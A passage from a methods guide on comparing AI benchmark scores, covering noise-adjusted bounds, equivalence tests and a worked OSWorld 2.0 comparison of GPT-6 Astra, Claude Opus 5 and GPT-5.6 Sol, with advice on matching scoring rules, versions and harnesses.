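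$$\Phi\!\left(z+\frac{U-L}{\max(SE_L,SE_U)}\right)-\Phi(-z)=0.95$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If $L$ and $U$ are equal, $z$ is the usual 1.96. If they are far apart, the true score can be close to only one of them, so noise can push it outside the interval in only one direction and $z$ falls to 1.645. An interval two standard errors wide is already enough for the lower value.

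For example, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so its score on the full set would be between 71.5% and 76.1%. Each end of that interval has a standard error of 1.9 points. To allow for this noise, the analyst adds 3.1 points on either side, which more than doubles the interval's width, to 68.3–79.2%.

The same step can put a ranking in doubt even when the missing tasks alone would not. On the full set, GPT-5's lead over o3 was between 0.9 and 10.1 points. Adding sampling noise, using Wang's rule for the standard error of the gap, widens that interval to between −2.2 and 13.2 points, so o3 could be ahead. But the wider interval allows for both the worst case on the missing tasks and bad luck on the others. If GPT-5's lead were the same on the missing tasks as on the rest, its overall lead would be almost three standard errors. Reporting both intervals shows readers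 how much of the uncertainty comes from missing tasks and how much from noise.

When a formula gives the bounds, the analyst should account for noise in the reported score before applying the formula. Sol's pass@4 of 68.7% on 262 SRE-Bench tasks has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the one-sided limits are 64.0% and 73.4%. Converting the lower limit to a single-attempt score gives a floor of 22.5%, compared with 25.2% if noise is ignored.

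Bounds estimated from two separate tests can cross, with the floor above the ceiling. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) provides a method for this case. With benchmark scores, though, the analyst should first check whether the two tests used the same setup.

### Why an insignificant gap doesn't show equality

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI describes the new model as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to the old one in the categories without an asterisk. But a difference can fall short of significance because the test has too few prompts, not only because the models are equally good. On extremism, with about 53 prompts and a perfect score for the old model, the new one could have failed five prompts, or more than 9%, without the difference being statistically significant.

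OpenAI also says it found no meaningful difference on a test of gender bias because the models' confidence intervals overlap. That rule misses real differences. If two scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors, but an unpaired test finds a significant difference at 2.8, and a paired test often finds one at an even smaller gap.

A confidence interval for the gap is more informative than calling the gap "insignificant". For Astra and Fable 5.1 on Tier 4, the approximate 95% interval runs from −1 to 21 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a very large one.

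To show that two models are practically equal, the analyst needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, the analyst chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The models count as practically equal if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin in both directions. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

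Even an exact tie may not be enough to show that two models' scores are within a chosen margin of each other. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 tasks, but their results differed on 36, so the paired standard error is 1.2 points and the 90% interval for the difference in their scores runs from −2.0 to 2.0. That interval barely fits within a margin of 2 points and does not fit within a margin of 1. At the same rate of disagreement, showing that they are within 1 point of each other would require a tie on a benchmark of about 1,950 tasks.

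## One comparison worked from start to finish

In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use benchmark, with 72.6%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 65.7%. Anthropic's latest figure for Opus 5 is 75.4%, which would put it ahead of Astra. Checking these rankings requires most of the methods described so far, and the published evidence is enough to answer only part of the question.

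*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the model files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and a guide, and an email that arrives midway changes the claim. When the model stops, the grader checks the final state of the machine against an average of 27 weighted checkpoints per task. These checks give the partial score (the average credit) and the strict pass rate (the share of tasks completed in full) described earlier.

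### Filling in the recording sheet

The sheet needs four columns because Opus 5 has three different scores in the two companies' documents.

| Setting | Astra, 72.6%; Sol, 65.7% | Opus 5, 70.2% | Opus 5, 70.57% | Opus 5, 75.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Partial | Partial | "First-attempt success rate" | Partial |
| Tasks included | Offline subset; number not stated | Offline subset; number not stated | Not stated | 108 |
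| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated | 5 | 5 |
| Selection rule | Not stated | Not stated | None (mean of the 5) | None (mean of the 5) |
| Refusals | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for Opus 5 |
| Benchmark version | August 8 | August 8 | Not stated; earlier than August 8 | August, with later fixes |
| Harness | Latency simulation; rest not stated | Official settings | Default settings, 500 steps | Default settings, 500 steps |
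| Effort level | Best of all settings | Best of all settings | Max (the card's default) | Max |
| Model snapshot | Research environment or API | Not stated | Final (the card's default) | Not stated |
| Grader | Not stated | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8, with changed scripts |
| Run by | OpenAI | The benchmark's authors | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Source | Launch post, September | Launch post, September | Opus 5 card, July | Fable 5.1 card, September |

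The offline subset contains the tasks that work without internet access. The fixes in the last column came partly from the benchmark's developers and partly from Anthropic, which told them about faults in the task setup and grading scripts. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the fixes affected.

The 70.57% is almost certainly a partial score, although it is called a "success rate", which sounds like a strict pass rate. A strict pass rate over five full runs would be based on 540 grades, and it could not equal 70.57%, because 381 successes would give 70.56% and 382 would give 70.74%. In September, Anthropic also reported a strict pass rate of only 39.6% for the same model.

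The strict rates in the September card can be converted to exact counts, since only one count out of 540 rounds to each rate. Opus 5 completed 214 attempts in full, Fable 5.1 completed 225 and the older Fable 5 completed 195. Both Fable models scored zero on tasks where safeguards intervened, so their counts may understate what they can do.

The source of the 70.2% is harder to trace. OpenAI says that the benchmark's authors reproduced it on the official leaderboard. But according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), a tracker updated on the day of Astra's launch, the official leaderboard hadn't changed since June 25, a month before Opus 5 came out. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, has a later leaderboard, *OSWorld 2.0*, with ten entries for Opus 5, none of them 70.2%. The benchmark's authors may have calculated the offline score from runs that the leaderboard lists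 only as a combined total, or they may have updated the official page later on launch day.

Two of those ten entries are for max effort. One has a partial score of 77.67% and a strict rate of 44.33%, and the other has 68.31% and 31.43%. Neither strict rate equals a whole number of tasks out of 108. If each entry is a single run, the rates match 43 of 97 tasks and 33 of 105, so some tasks probably went unscored.

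Missing tasks alone can't explain the difference. If the partial scores cover those 97 and 105 tasks, the formula from "Restoring tasks that were left out" gives 69.8–79.9% for the first entry on all 108 tasks and 66.4–69.2% for the second. These ranges don't overlap, so the entries must also differ in some other way, such as the benchmark version, the harness or luck.

### The order of corrections

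With the sheet filled in, the analyst works through the possible corrections in this order:

1. Match the scoring rule.
2. Match the benchmark version and the grading.
3. Match the tasks, or bound the effect of the missing ones.
4. Match the attempts, selection rule and treatment of refusals.
5. Estimate the effect of the harness and effort level from anchor models.
6. Add sampling noise.

The first two steps check whether the scores measure the same thing. They come first because bounding the effect of missing tasks is useless if the remaining tasks have changed too. Estimates come after exact corrections and bounds because an offset between two unmatched scores includes every difference between them, not just the harness. Noise comes last, except in pass@k conversions, because it widens whatever range the other steps leave.

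The three scores in OpenAI's table pass the first step and most of the second. All are partial scores on the August 8 version. The second step excludes the two Anthropic scores for Opus 5, one because it predates that version and the other because it comes from the modified tasks and grading.

With those changes, Opus 5's score rose 4.8 points between Anthropic's two cards, from 70.57% to 75.4%. Fable 5's rose 6.8 points, from the 66.1% that Steel.dev lists from the July card to 72.9%. Repairing broken tasks should help any model that can do them, but the repairs may have favored Claude somewhat because Anthropic probably found the faults while running Claude. The gains also include the effect of switching to the August version, and we can't separate the two effects using the published scores.

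The grader remains unknown for all three of OpenAI's figures. Yuan and colleagues report that checks by a language model made up 11.53% of the total score in the June version of the benchmark, so changing the grader could move a score on the full June version by at most 11.53 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, because Yuan and colleagues accepted a grading prompt only if it was consistently accurate with every supported grader. Even so, the bound doesn't rule out a grader effect larger than the 2.4-point lead.

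### What the missing tasks allow

All three models apparently ran on the same offline subset, so the third step needs no correction for a comparison on that subset. A claim about the whole benchmark requires the number of omitted tasks. OpenAI doesn't give that number, and the granularity check can't recover it from partial scores. One of Snorkel AI's entries implies 97 tasks, but other entries imply different totals, so 97 isn't a safe substitute.

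The analyst can still calculate the maximum number of tasks the subset can omit with each lead still certain to hold on all 108. That maximum is two for Astra's lead over Opus 5, four for Opus 5's lead over Sol, and six for Astra's lead over Sol.

A list of the omitted offline tasks would allow a better estimate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* collects task-by-task results for eight systems, so an analyst with the list could check whether those systems scored lower on the omitted tasks than on the rest.

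### Why partial scores can't rank strict pass rates

Epoch AI charts the strict pass rate on this benchmark, but OpenAI published only partial scores. Those scores put an upper limit on the strict rates but no useful lower limit.

Results for other systems suggest a more realistic range, but they don't establish a ranking. Steel.dev lists Simular's Sai agent at 73.0% partial and 28.25% strict. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has a lower partial score, 69.56%, but a higher strict rate, 39.25%. Astra's strict rate may well be between those two strict rates.

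An OpenAI model and a Claude model can also rank differently by partial score than by tasks completed. Yuan and colleagues found almost equal partial scores for GPT-5.5 (49.5%) and Claude Opus 4.8 with one tool call per step (49.3%), but Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. If the newer models differ in the same way, Opus 5 could complete more tasks than Astra despite its lower partial score.

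### Attempts, effort and harness

The fourth step produces no correction because the post gives neither the number of attempts nor the treatment of refusals. Either could affect the comparison. Steel.dev notes that Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon, also on the offline subset, is the best of three runs. If OpenAI averaged its runs, a fair comparison with Google's figure would need a further adjustment.

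The scores probably don't need correcting for effort. Snorkel AI has two Opus 5 entries at each of five effort levels. The higher partial score at each level rises steadily from 59.09% at low effort to 77.67% at max, and the lower one rises steadily from 54.89% to 68.31%. Under OpenAI's rule of reporting the best setting, the Opus 5 score would therefore probably come from max effort, which is also Anthropic's default.

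The harness is a bigger problem. Yuan and colleagues let some models make several tool calls per step, which they call batching. This raised Opus 4.8's partial score by 5.5 points but lowered Opus 4.7's by 0.2, so no single adjustment works even for two closely related models. OpenAI doesn't say whether Opus 5 used batching.

OpenAI also says its own two scores come from "latency simulations" but doesn't explain whether these only estimated the time taken or changed the runs. The difference could affect scores on the six tasks where the screen keeps changing while the model decides what to do.

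Sol is the obvious anchor for Astra, following "Calibrating against outside reruns". Snorkel AI lists Sol at 62.72%, 3.0 points below OpenAI's figure. Subtracting the same amount from Astra's score gives 69.6%, and the log-odds formula gives 69.9%. At either estimate, Astra would lead one of Snorkel AI's max-effort entries for Opus 5 by one or two points and trail the other by about eight.

The comparison should leave out this correction. OpenAI's score for Sol at its July launch was 62.6%, almost identical to Snorkel AI's. The 3.0-point offset may therefore come from the switch to the August offline subset rather than the harness, and applying the correction to Astra's score could add an error.

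### Adding the noise

The usual formula for pass-or-fail tasks gives only an upper limit on the noise in a partial-credit score. The figures in the September card also give a lower limit. Opus 5 earned full credit on 39.6% of its attempts and averaged 75.4% across all of them, so it averaged about 59% on the attempts it didn't complete. The spread is smallest if every incomplete attempt earned the same score, and largest if each earned either no credit or nearly full credit.

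For a single run of 108 tasks, these extremes give standard errors of 1.9 and 4.1 points. By the rule of thumb in "Testing whether the remaining gap exceeds noise", the gap between two models has about the same standard error as one score. If the other models' scores are spread out like those of Opus 5, the threshold for a significant gap is then somewhere between 3.8 and 8.1 points.

Astra's 2.4-point lead over Opus 5 is below even the lowest threshold. Opus 5's 4.5-point lead over Sol and Astra's 6.9-point lead over Sol are both within the uncertain range. A smaller subset would raise the threshold, and averaging over several runs would lower it.

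### The results

| Figure | Published value | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, offline partial score | 72.6% | Unchanged | Reported |
| Opus 5, offline partial score | 70.2% | Unchanged; public entry not found | Reported |
| Sol, offline partial score | 65.7% | Unchanged | Reported |
| Opus 5, July score | 70.57% | Partial score, not a strict pass rate | Reported |
| Opus 5, September partial score | 75.4% | Unchanged; modified tasks and grading | Reported |
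| Opus 5, September strict pass rate | 39.6% | 214 of 540 attempts | Recovered exactly |
| Astra, offline strict pass rate | None | 0–72.6% | Bounded |
| Opus 5, offline strict pass rate | None | 0–70.2% | Bounded |
| Sol, offline strict pass rate | None | 0–65.7% | Bounded |
| Number of tasks in the offline subset | None | None | Not recoverable |
| Astra and Sol, all 108 tasks, August 8 version | None | None | Not recoverable |
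| Astra on Anthropic's modified tasks | None | None | Not recoverable |

The published order correctly describes OpenAI's table, but the evidence doesn't support a complete ranking because it doesn't show whether Astra or Opus 5 is better at this kind of work.

Sol's third place has more support. Opus 5 leads Sol by 4.5 points in OpenAI's table, by 8.0 when each company's July figure is used, and by at least 5.6 on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Astra leads Sol by 6.9 points in tests run by the company that made both models. Because these results agree, Sol's rank is less likely to be an accident of one test setup. But the tests share most of their tasks, so the agreement doesn't rule out task noise.

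### Working rules

The first rule is to apply the same corrections to every developer's scores. Anthropic's 75.4% for Opus 5 comes from repaired tasks that Astra never ran on, so it isn't comparable to Astra's 72.6%. Using it would turn Opus 5's 2.4-point deficit into a 2.8-point lead.

The analyst should also choose the corrections and preferred sources before looking at the ranking. Astra leads Opus 5 by 4.3 points if the analyst uses Snorkel AI's lower max-effort entry for Opus 5, and trails by 5.1 if they use the higher one. After seeing those results, the analyst could easily invent a plausible reason for either choice. Writing down a rule beforehand, such as "use the benchmark authors' run on the latest version", prevents this. If the rule proves unworkable, the analyst should record what they changed and why.

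Each original figure and its settings should stay beside the new one. Yutori ranks Fable 5.1's 77.9%, Astra's 72.6% and Opus 5's 70.6% in one list without mentioning the offline subset or the modified tasks. It also gives Astra's effort level as "Max", although OpenAI says only that it reports the best result at any level. Steel.dev attaches a note to each score, which makes errors easier to trace. For example, it derived GPT-6.1 Sol's 70.5% from OpenAI's statement that the model was 2.1 points below Astra, so correcting Astra's score would also change Sol's.

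Even people close to a benchmark can quote its scores imprecisely. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the benchmark's lead author, puts Fable 5.1's strict pass rate above 45%, but Anthropic's card gives 41.7%. A reader can catch the difference by checking the original figure.

Estimates built on other estimates need extra care. Opus 5 scored 5.2 points higher in Anthropic's modified test than in OpenAI's table. Adding that difference to Astra's score gives 77.8%, almost level with Fable 5.1's 77.9%, while the log-odds formula gives 77.5%. This near tie depends on an adjustment taken from one model, made by a different company. Even Anthropic's two models improved by different amounts between its July and September tests, 4.8 and 6.8 points.

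Adding Opus 5's 4.8-point gain as a separate correction for the benchmark version would raise Astra to 82.6%, but the 5.2-point offset already includes much of the same change. Even when two corrections don't overlap, their errors combine. Standard errors of 2 and 3 points give 3.6 if they are independent, and as much as 5 if they have a common cause. An analyst who can't estimate those errors should stop at the last figure that doesn't depend on estimating them.

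Finally, the analyst should ask the developer before alleging concealment. OpenAI labeled its scores as coming from the offline subset and disclosed that someone else had run Opus 5. Google used the same subset, so it wasn't a private selection by OpenAI. The analyst could ask OpenAI how many tasks the subset contains, how many times each model ran, which grader marked the results and where the Opus 5 run is published. Anthropic could say which tasks and grading scripts it changed. The analyst should add any answers to the sheet with their dates.
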